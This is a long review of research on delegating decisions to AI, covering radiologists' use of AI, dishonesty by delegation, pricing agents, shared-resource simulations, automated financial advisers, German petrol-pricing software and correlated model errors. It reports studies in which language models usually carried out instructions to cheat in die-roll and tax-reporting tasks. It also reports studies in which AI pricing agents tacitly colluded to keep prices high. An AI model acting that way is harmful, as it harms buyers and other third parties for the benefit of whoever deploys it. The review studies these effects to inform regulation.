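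People sometimes rely on AI too little. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues. The radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as an independent second opinion, even though the tool often used the same information they did. A bonus for disagreeing with the AI would probably have worsened their performance.

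Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. This policy avoids paying people to check work that is nearly always right, but nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

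### Letting a machine do the cheating

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues found that people who delegate can benefit from misconduct that they would not commit themselves (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the studies used a die-roll task in which people report the number they rolled and earn more for higher numbers, so anyone who rolls a two can gain by reporting a six.

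When participants reported their own rolls, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave the instruction. Some wrote rules for what the machine should report for each roll, and about three quarters of them were honest. Some chose the machine's training data, and about half were honest. The last group set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and only 12 to 16 per cent asked for full accuracy.

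Participants who used the dial never had to ask for a lie. A person who writes "if the roll is two, report six" knows exactly what will happen, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. A manager does the same by telling a pricing or claims system to maximise revenue without asking how. Part of the effect may instead have come from some participants taking the researchers' offer of a profit setting as permission. Users of commercial software with a similar setting would have the same excuse.

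In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions less than half the time, while the models usually complied, and GPT-4 did so more than nine times in ten in the die-roll task. Results were similar in a task where participants reported income for tax. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance more than general appeals to honesty did, but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more or less often, but the participants' preference for the dial does not depend on the model.

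If liability required proof of an order to cheat, it would cover the people who wrote dishonest rules but miss the far larger number who cheated by turning the dial. Liability for the result would cover both groups, but also honest users whose systems misbehaved. A regulator could instead require delegators to state what the system may not do, which would make it harder to use a vague instruction as an excuse. But even with explicit rules, about a quarter of participants cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves.

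One likely reason is that people feel less responsible for what an intermediary does, although their choices alone cannot prove what they felt. The effect also occurs when the intermediary is human. In the experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants either divided money with a stranger themselves or hired another participant to decide for them. The strangers received much less when hired agents decided, and often almost nothing. Participants could choose between agents, so agents who shared generously tended to lose clients. Sellers of AI agents could face the same pressure if customers can see which product earns them more but not how.

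### Delegation that holds people to a plan

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) studied a game that resembles climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units of money and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. A fair share is 20 units each, but every player would prefer the others to pay.

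Some groups played the game themselves. In others, each participant chose or programmed an artificial agent to play for them and could not interfere once the game began. Groups that delegated reached the target more often. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

The researchers attribute the result to commitment. A player who meant to contribute may stop after seeing others give nothing in the early rounds, and may be tempted to stop near the end when the others look likely to cover the gap. An agent that follows a fixed plan does neither. A participant who delegates also has to think about all ten rounds at once, before the other players have done anything to anger them.

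The structure of the game helps explain why its results differ from those of the die-roll studies. A player whose partners have contributed 100 units can give the last 20 and keep 20 for certain, or give nothing and have a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Giving the 20 is in that player's interest, so the agent only has to hold its owner to a sensible plan. A cheat in the die-roll task loses nothing when others suffer. The same is true of a user who saves 1 euro by costing a thousand strangers 0.2 cents each. That user's restraint would prevent no larger disaster, so commitment alone gives them no reason to hold back.

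A tax or a quota could change this by making restraint worthwhile for each user. An agent with a fixed plan might then show restraint more steadily than a person would. A rule could also create a threshold on purpose, for example by returning a deposit to every firm in an industry only if their combined automated activity stays below a limit. Six players are few enough for each one's contribution to matter, but in an industry with thousands of firms, each would again be tempted to leave the restraint to others.

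### From a short session to a job

The paradox concerns rare errors, which are hard to include in short experiments. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, only 3 per cent of 30-image sessions would contain an AI mistake. Holstein and colleagues deliberately chose ten images on which people do better than the AI, so their participants had frequent reasons to doubt it. A reviewer who has approved 5,000 correct outputs in a row has less reason for doubt. A five-minute task also cannot show how attention fades over months.

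The stakes also differ from those at work. Holstein's participants earned 81 pence on average for their performance, and people who cheated in the die-roll task took small sums from a research budget, not from a patient or a tenant. Employees risk their jobs and reputations, and many care about the people affected, which could make them more careful than any bonus would. Deadlines, and colleagues who may approve everything without consequence, could make them less careful, and it is hard to say which influence is stronger. Most employees receive a fixed salary, so an employer could not simply copy the bonus schemes.

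No experiment of this kind lets the employer redesign the job. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that employers will redesign jobs because AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. To get careful work, a firm must pay at least (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q) for a good result, where c_H and c_L are the worker's costs of careful and adequate effort and q is the chance that adequate effort succeeds anyway.

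Suppose careful effort costs a worker 20 and always succeeds, adequate effort costs 10 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a good result is worth 300 to the firm. The firm must pay 50 to get careful work, which leaves it with 250 and the worker with 30 after the cost of effort. If AI then cuts the two effort costs to 18 and 4, careful work requires pay of 70 and leaves the firm with 230. The firm earns more, 236, by accepting adequate work at an average wage of 4. The worker, who has no better offer elsewhere, then gains nothing. Both are worse off than before the AI arrived, though any worker on the old contract would have used it to save effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in investment firms, where better AI raises the pay needed to prevent shirking because a project is more likely to succeed without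 the worker's effort.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models a department whose staff gradually lose, over years, the ability to work unaided unless they practise. To maintain their skill, they must handle a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases unaided, where γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how much they learn from an AI failure and π is the AI's failure rate. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50 per cent when the AI fails on a tenth of cases and 99 per cent when it fails on one in a thousand. For radiology, the paper estimates a share above 90 per cent, which would cancel most of the time that AI saves.

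That conclusion depends on people learning only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers whether checking a correct output might build some skill. If it teaches a fifth as much as a failure does, the 99 per cent in the example falls to 33. Planted errors might also help. If catching one teaches as much as catching a genuine mistake, planting them in 5 per cent of cases would reduce the share to about 66 per cent. An employer could then pay for attention and training with the same bonus, but finding out whether skills held up would take a trial lasting years with real staff.

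## Experiments with groups of AI agents

A trial with real staff can take years, but researchers can simulate years of trading between AI agents, change one rule and rerun the simulation. Field studies can't be repeated this way, because other conditions change along with the rule.

An ordinary program runs the simulated market. It sets whatever the agents can't change, such as how buyers respond to prices or how fast fish breed. In each round, it sends every agent a text describing that agent's goal and recent results. The agents reply with a price, a catch or a choice of supplier, and the program works out the consequences. To test a rule, researchers ideally repeat the run with the same random events and change only that rule.

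### Sellers that keep prices high without an agreement

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing only its own price. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, tracks how profitable each has been, and gradually settles on the best. Their two programs never communicated. If one cut its price, the other responded with a cut, and both later returned to the high price. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews a dispute over such results, which some researchers attribute to programs that stop experimenting too early.

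Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the experiment in 2024 with GPT-4 as the seller. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they wanted to know whether language models would reach high prices without anyone instructing or intending them to. The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention coordination, and an inspector who read them would have found nothing illegal. Prices still soon rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. The agents' written plans included concerns about price wars.

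In those experiments every seller used the same software, which is unlikely in a real market. Lee put four sellers in one market and ran them on cheap models from four companies. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. A unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.33, and a price of 2.05 maximizes the sellers' total profit. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one drops its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each, so prices stay high only if every seller forgoes that easy extra profit.

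In the table, 0 per cent is the profit sellers would earn under competition, and 100 per cent is the most they could earn together. The middle column shows the average price the same models charged when each was the only seller in its market.

| Sellers | Average price | Same models in separate markets | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | | 24% |
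| Four GPT | 2.62 | | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 33% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 35% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −4% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −11% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2.08 | 2% |

In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to around 3, which is more than a cartel would charge, and many buyers left the market. The sellers made little profit even though they were not competing.

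Lee concludes from the profits that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion, but all seven mixed markets were cheaper on average than the same models in separate markets. The market with one of each model was the cheapest of the eleven. Some prices in the separate markets had been too high even to maximize the sellers' profit, so part of the price drop did not reduce profit. Gemini and Claude charged about the same together as they did apart, but their prices settled closer to 2.05 and they earned more. With 20 runs per market, some of these differences may be chance, and none of the seven effects on profit remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for the seven comparisons.

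Gemini opened every run at 3.00 and usually settled at the highest price. Of the three models that colluded, it earned the least in mixed markets, because its rivals priced a few cents below it and took more of the customers. A fine for leading price increases would therefore fall on the seller that gained least. A charge on each seller's excess margin would also apply to the sellers that followed, but to set it, the authority would have to estimate the competitive price.

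### Which differences and which rules lower prices

Differences in goals and information may matter more for collusion between AI agents than differences in brand. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI sellers built mainly on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers instructed to value future profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 7 per cent when one seller had less access to data on its rival's past prices. The markup was between 2 and 8 per cent when a language model faced a Q-learning program, and 21 per cent when a larger language model faced a smaller one.

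A patient seller paired with one that cared only about immediate profit charged 10 per cent above the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues infer that a difference in patience itself disrupts collusion, but the presence of an impatient seller may be enough to explain the result. Two impatient sellers charged roughly the competitive price, so 10 per cent is about what one would expect from averaging the prices in markets with two patient sellers and markets with two impatient ones.

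Adding sellers eventually lowered prices. They were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Prices in Lee's market of four DeepSeek sellers were 13 per cent above the competitive level, close to the 11 per cent found here, although the model versions and market details differed. An authority can act on some of these findings, for example by restricting the exchange of price data or blocking mergers that leave few sellers, but it can hardly make firms less patient.

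Telling agents not to collude is a simpler rule, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of language models chose how much to supply. Writing a ban into their instructions did not reduce collusion, but enforcing the ban through a mechanism outside the agents did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the effect may depend on the model or the wording. A firm that profits from high prices also has little reason to write such an instruction, and would need some penalty to make writing one worthwhile.

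### Shared resources

Users of a shared resource can save it by cooperating, whereas cooperation between sellers harms buyers. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute.

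If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 12 tonnes once and everyone then goes back to 10, the lake refills only to 96 tonnes, then to 92, 84, 68 and 36. In the sixth month there are too few fish for everyone to take 10 tonnes. A fixed quota of 10 tonnes therefore works only if nobody ever exceeds it. With a quota of 9 tonnes, the lake would have been full again a month later. A quota of one tenth of the current stock for each agent would have kept the stock at 96 tonnes.

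GovSim's agents could discuss limits between rounds, but nothing enforced their agreements. All but the most capable models of the time failed to preserve the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Those models are more than two years old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

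In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents that each behave well alone can still exhaust shared resources such as computing power, public databases and open-source code. They want researchers to design sanctions, norms and other institutions for groups of agents. This is a position paper, but some of them had tested one such institution in 2025. In their game, each agent decided how much to contribute to a common fund and whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward contributors or punish free riders.

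Some models sustained high contributions, while others gradually stopped contributing. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less than some simpler models. One possible reason is that punishing a free rider costs the punisher money but benefits everyone, so an agent that calculates carefully leaves the punishing to others. If so, a rule that relies on agents to police each other could become less effective as agents become more capable, and an outside authority would have to collect the fines.

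### Agents that make the same choice

Some social problems require agents to choose differently from one another, and language models are bad at this. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and some earned a reward for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

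| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models responded to the reward, and many wrote that they needed an obscure answer. But a copy that reasons the same way is likely to think of the same obscure answer. At the rates in the table, if ten people each had to choose something different, one or two of the 45 possible pairs would choose the same answer, compared with about twelve for ten copies of a model.

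Choosing at random would solve much of this. Two agents that pick a month at random match only 8 per cent of the time. Models did better when told to list many valid answers and choose one at random, and when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more varied. People still did better at every temperature tested. The models ranged from 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 per cent for Google's Gemma 3, and those that reason before answering generally did better. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

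### A freight market that pushes back

When many agents in a market choose the same option, the consequences can lead them to choose different ones. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates fifty shippers, each with one load a day for thirty days, and twenty carriers with limited capacity. Each shipper's agent ranks three carriers. If the first is full, the load goes to the second and then the third, and if all three are full, it is not shipped. Carriers that get more requests than they can handle raise their prices the next day.

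On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79 per cent of first choices on average. By the end of the month their share had fallen to 42 per cent, still far above the 18 per cent that random choice would give. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent. The correction raised the average price for shippers from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their gain from using the market.

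The first-day rush happened before the market had any history, so it came from the agents' shared preferences. Given the same carriers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. In the case the researchers describe, that carrier was both cheap and reliable, so many human shippers might have chosen it too, but the simulation included none for comparison. All fifty agents also used the same instruction template, which the researchers call a worst case.

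How long the crowding lasted depended on the market's rules. A higher price for a crowded carrier works somewhat like a corrective tax, except that the carrier keeps the money. When the researchers made prices change at a fifth of the original speed, the favourite lost its share more slowly but ended the month at a similar level, because full carriers still turned loads away.

The number of carriers listed for each shipper made a large difference for some models. If every list contains three carriers drawn at random from the twenty, each carrier appears on average on the lists of seven or eight of the fifty shippers. With lists of ten it appears on 25, and with lists of twenty it appears on all fifty. When GPT made the choices, the top three carriers' final share stayed at or below 31 per cent for lists of up to ten and rose to 43 per cent for lists of twenty. When Claude made them, the share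 stayed between 25 and 31 per cent at every list length.

Showing how much room each carrier had left that day worked best. It cut the top three carriers' final share from 46 to 29 per cent and more than doubled the shippers' gain, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. Some of this gain came from moving loads that would otherwise have stayed behind, so it was not just a transfer from carriers to shippers. A freight platform would benefit from publishing this information, as a hiring platform would from publishing interview numbers, so it might do so without a tax or legal requirement.

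Splitting the shippers between the three companies' models lowered the share to 41 per cent, but with only five runs this could be chance. In the naming experiment, using different models cut unwanted matches from 27 to 9 per cent. The results probably differ because the models had no reason to favour the same obscure city, but could all judge the same carrier best. Displaying carriers' true reliability also made no detectable difference, but reliability never affected deliveries in this simulation, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it.

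### Household savings under automatic management

Investors can damage each other by selling at the same time, even if they disagree about which shares to buy. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, simulates AI advisers that manage household savings and measures how far they deepen falls in the stock market. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set how much their opinions agree using published measurements of real models. The share prices come from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The AI providers' market shares come from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent.

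With those shares, the advisers' opinions are only as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Spreading clients over an unlimited number of providers would raise that number to 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to agree.

Each adviser also applies automatic rules to protect its client. Half of the advisers reduce the client's shareholdings when recent price swings exceed a target, and 30 per cent halve the shareholdings when the client's savings have fallen 15 per cent from their peak. These precautions are sensible for one household, but the advisers measure the same price swings with the same formula, so many of them sell on the same day.

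Forced selling can feed on itself. If each fall in prices triggers sales that cause a further fall κ times as large, an initial fall grows by the multiplier

1 / (1 − κ).

With κ at 0.5, a fall of 1 per cent leads to further falls of 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. With κ at 0.8 the total is 5 per cent, and if κ reaches 1 the total has no limit. κ rises with the share of the market that the advisers manage and with how strongly their rules react.

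The full simulation does not produce such a runaway fall, because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06, a multiplier of about 1.06, even in a harsher version where every adviser used an automatic rule and later sales moved the price as much as earlier ones. Most of the damage therefore comes from many advisers selling at once rather than from sales that trigger more sales.

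Kohli measures that damage by the five-day fall that the advisers cause in the worst 1 per cent of cases. This fall is 0.6 per cent when they manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent when they manage 5 per cent and 2.2 per cent when they manage 15 per cent. Automatic advisers that check portfolios constantly cause falls roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as advisers with the same opinions that review them once a month, on different days for different clients.

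Kohli also replayed past crises with advisers managing 10 per cent of the market. The 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7 per cent in these shares, became 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the slower 2008 crisis, the low point was 1.5 percentage points shallower. These figures leave out professional investors who might foresee the selling and either buy at low prices or sell first and deepen the fall.

The table shows how several measures changed the damage when advisers managed 5 per cent of the market. The last column gives the effect on clients' yearly returns, adjusted for risk.

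| Measure | Change in worst falls | Clients' returns (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% | 0.0 |
| Much more personal opinions | +6% | +0.4 |
| Strong random noise in opinions | +12% | −2.3 |
| Spread trades over five days | −24% | +0.4 |
| Vary the settings of the automatic rules | −52% | 0.0 |
| Cap advisers' daily trading after heavy flows | −35% | 0.0 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.4 |

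Measures that varied the advisers' opinions did not reduce the worst falls. An adviser that likes one company usually buys it by selling another, so opinions mostly move money between shares, whereas the automatic rules sell everything at once. Varying the rules' settings worked best for those that respond to price swings, and slower trading worked best for those that respond to losses. The combined measures produced a small gain in returns, but it disappeared or reversed in some of Kohli's further tests, so the safer conclusion is that they did not measurably reduce clients' returns.

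Having several providers helps when one of them fails. In Kohli's model, a burst of false bad news that reached only the dominant provider pushed the market down by about 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. If the same news reached every provider and made them all pessimistic, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent however many there were.

Kohli changes the rules for all advisers at once, so the simulation does not test whether one firm would make the change alone. A firm that sells slowly while its rivals sell immediately may get worse prices for its clients. If so, the advisers face a social dilemma, and staggered selling would need a regulation or a fee on selling when many others are selling. Kohli did not test a fee. The simulation does include a trading halt like those that stock exchanges already use after steep falls, but the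 halt takes effect only after much of the fall has happened.

### Proposed rules for agent markets

Several proposals for governing AI agents go well beyond what these experiments have tried. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, with clear limits on what the recipient may do. It would match supervision to the task. Writing software that a computer can check requires little trust, while making a financial trade or deleting a database calls for stricter limits because these actions are hard to undo.

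Tomašev and colleagues are especially concerned about chains in which one agent passes work to another. If each agent accepts any request that breaks no explicit rule, a misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. If each of five agents misreads 2 per cent of requests, nearly 10 per cent of tasks will go wrong somewhere. The paper proposes that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. An experiment could measure how many errors this catches and how much time it takes, but the proposal is still conceptual. It would also do little about a clear, harmless-looking request that costs a thousand strangers a fraction of a cent each.

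A rule also needs someone with the power to apply it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The freight platform is a shared environment, and its operator can decide what every agent sees. Sellers that set prices on their own websites have no such operator, so a limit on their agents would have to come from law or from an agreement between the sellers, which competition authorities might prohibit.

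Kohli's cap on trading falls between these cases, because it depends on the combined trades of competing firms that will not show each other their clients' accounts. Each firm would submit an encrypted total, so that the supervisor sees only the sum, with random noise added to protect individual clients. In the simulation, a cap based on the noisy sum worked as well as one based on exact figures when the total covered a million clients or more. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23 per cent of days and held up ordinary trading.

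## Studies of automated decisions already in use

Sellers in a simulated market can keep prices high without any agreement. The best evidence so far on whether this happens in a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations earned higher margins after adopting the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when every station adopted the software.

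### Working out which stations used software

No public record shows which fuel stations use pricing software, so the researchers had to infer this from prices. Since August 2013, every German station has had to report each price change in real time to a government unit, which passes it on to apps and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The researchers therefore had every station's full price history from January 2016 to December 2018.

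*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the four researchers, lists four signs of automated pricing: how many times a day a station changes its price, how quickly it responds to competitors, and how strongly it reacts to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. For each station and each sign, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter of automated pricing if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station might go from four price changes a day to nine and, in the same month, start responding to its rivals within minutes instead of hours. About 20 per cent of stations were counted as adopters.

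Some of these stations will have been wrongly identified as using the software. Every price history has a week of sharpest change, even if nothing important happened, and a new owner could change several pricing habits at once. But coincidental changes would have been spread over the whole period, and most of the dates fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors' publicity suggests that the software became widely available.

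Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. An ambitious new manager, for example, might buy it but would have raised margins anyway. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software for all its stations, and that decision should not depend on a new manager in one town. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the brand's general pricing policy. In an earlier draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also predicted adoption from local broadband quality, since most pricing software runs over the internet. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

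### One adopter, two adopters and the delay

Clark and Ershov estimate that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 per cent on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all had adopted than where none had.

Drivers would hardly have noticed the increase, because the margin is a small part of the price. In the 2021 draft, two-station markets without software had an average margin of 8.4 cents a litre and an average price of 1.35 euros. When both stations adopted the software, the price rose by about 4 cents, adding 2 euros to a 50-litre tank. The margin rose by 3.2 cents, so a station selling 3 million litres a year would earn an extra 96,000 euros.

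When only one of two stations adopted, neither station's margin changed detectably. The table gives the draft's estimates of how the average margin in two-station markets changed over time, in cents per litre, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both stations adopted | Range for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
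| 7 to 12 months | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Over 12 months | −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

The delay helps explain why margins rose. If the software had forecast demand better, or set prices too high by mistake, margins should have risen as soon as stations installed it. They should rise slowly if the programs were gradually learning that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. In the laboratory experiments by Calvano and colleagues, profits barely changed for the first 500,000 rounds, which is almost a year at one round per minute.

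A competition authority that ran a six-month trial would have found a rise of 0.6 cents, too small to distinguish from chance, and would probably have approved the software.

The delay is less certain than the rise. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so few markets contribute to the last row, and its range overlaps with the ranges in the two rows above it. The earliest adopters may also have differed from the rest.

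After two rival stations had both adopted automated pricing, each was 18 percentage points more likely to follow the other's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow an increase. Before adoption, the more expensive station in a pair undercut the cheaper one on about three days in thirty, but it almost never did so afterward. The finding about faster responses is partly circular, because the researchers used response speed to identify adopters. However, this does not explain why stations responded faster only to cuts.

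Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, use a model to show that simple pricing programs can also raise prices without collusion, even when each firm competes as hard as it can. As Assad and colleagues interpret that model, prices should rise most where one firm has much better technology than its rival. The petrol data show no increase in those markets, so this explanation fits the data poorly.

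A bigger gap is that the researchers could not see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German petrol retailers adopted a program from one developer, a2i Systems. If two rivals used the same supplier, it could have coordinated their prices. Tenants in the United States allege that the rent-setting software RealPage did this for landlords. If the rivals used different products, the programs probably learned on their own not to undercut each other. A regulator could deal with a common supplier directly, but would find it much harder to control what separate programs learn. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which of these happened.

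The estimates have also changed between versions of the study. *Algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 review, rated the 2020 version "weak positive" evidence. The estimated increase with two adopters was then about 28 per cent. It later rose to almost 40 per cent, but an announcement by MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, for a talk by Ershov gave 30 per cent. The 2021 draft classed 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent, while the summary of the accepted paper put these figures at 20 and 15 per cent. Margins rise when every local rival adopts in all versions, so that result deserves more confidence than any of the percentages.

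Most of this harm is a transfer from drivers to stations. People who need to drive buy nearly as much petrol at 1.39 euros as at 1.35, so stations gain roughly what drivers lose. A tax on every installation would be poorly targeted, because it would also fall on stations with no local rival and on those that are the only local adopter, whose software did not measurably raise margins.

The reporting rule helps drivers find cheap fuel, and without it the researchers could not have detected the increase. But it also gives pricing programs an immediate and complete view of their rivals' prices. In simulations by Keppo and colleagues, sellers charged less when one of them had less of this information.

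### Different models, the same mistakes

A person whom one system misjudges can often go elsewhere, unless the other systems make the same mistake. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often this happens with commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, all the available systems failed on the same cases more often than independent errors would explain. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to cases that another system already got right.

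Errors in the datasets may explain part of this overlap. If the answer key is wrong about an item, every system that gets the item right will be marked wrong. The study also used test data, so it does not show how many people lost a job or a loan.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four possible answers, models that chose at random among the wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so a common origin may not explain all the agreement. But larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, buying from several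 suppliers will protect people less as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) reported even stronger overlap in forecasting. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and scientific results, and asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each event. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Some models had probably learned the outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 without the 154 questions where this was suspected.

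Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise. The correlation does not support such a strong claim, because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If one model answered 30 per cent to every question and another always answered 70, they would disagree every time, but the correlation between their errors would be exactly 1. Two models that picked their forecasts at random would have an error correlation of about 0.86 if half the events happened and the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

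A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research rather than from forecasts on the same questions. The clearest sign of a shared mistake in the study is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

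### Whether the models' errors reach people

Errors that models share do more damage if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro checked whether the community forecast had moved towards the models' answer between the last forecast before 1 November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023.

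It had, slightly, but forecasts also move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' answers tend to lie in that direction too. Spiro separated the two influences with the equation

Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + ε,

where Δ is the change in the community forecast, R is the distance from the old forecast to the actual outcome, D is the distance from the old forecast to the models' answer, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023. If the models' answer was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community moved up by about a quarter of a point, beyond any movement towards the truth. The 95 per cent range runs from −0.3 to +0.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or several times the estimate. Even if the estimate were exactly right, a study of this size would have had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

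There are more basic reasons not to find this reassuring. The second forecast came only about two months after the launch, when few people regularly consulted chatbots. The models whose answers Spiro used did not yet exist, so nobody could have copied them. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the study about a claims handler in 2026 who sees an AI recommendation on every file.

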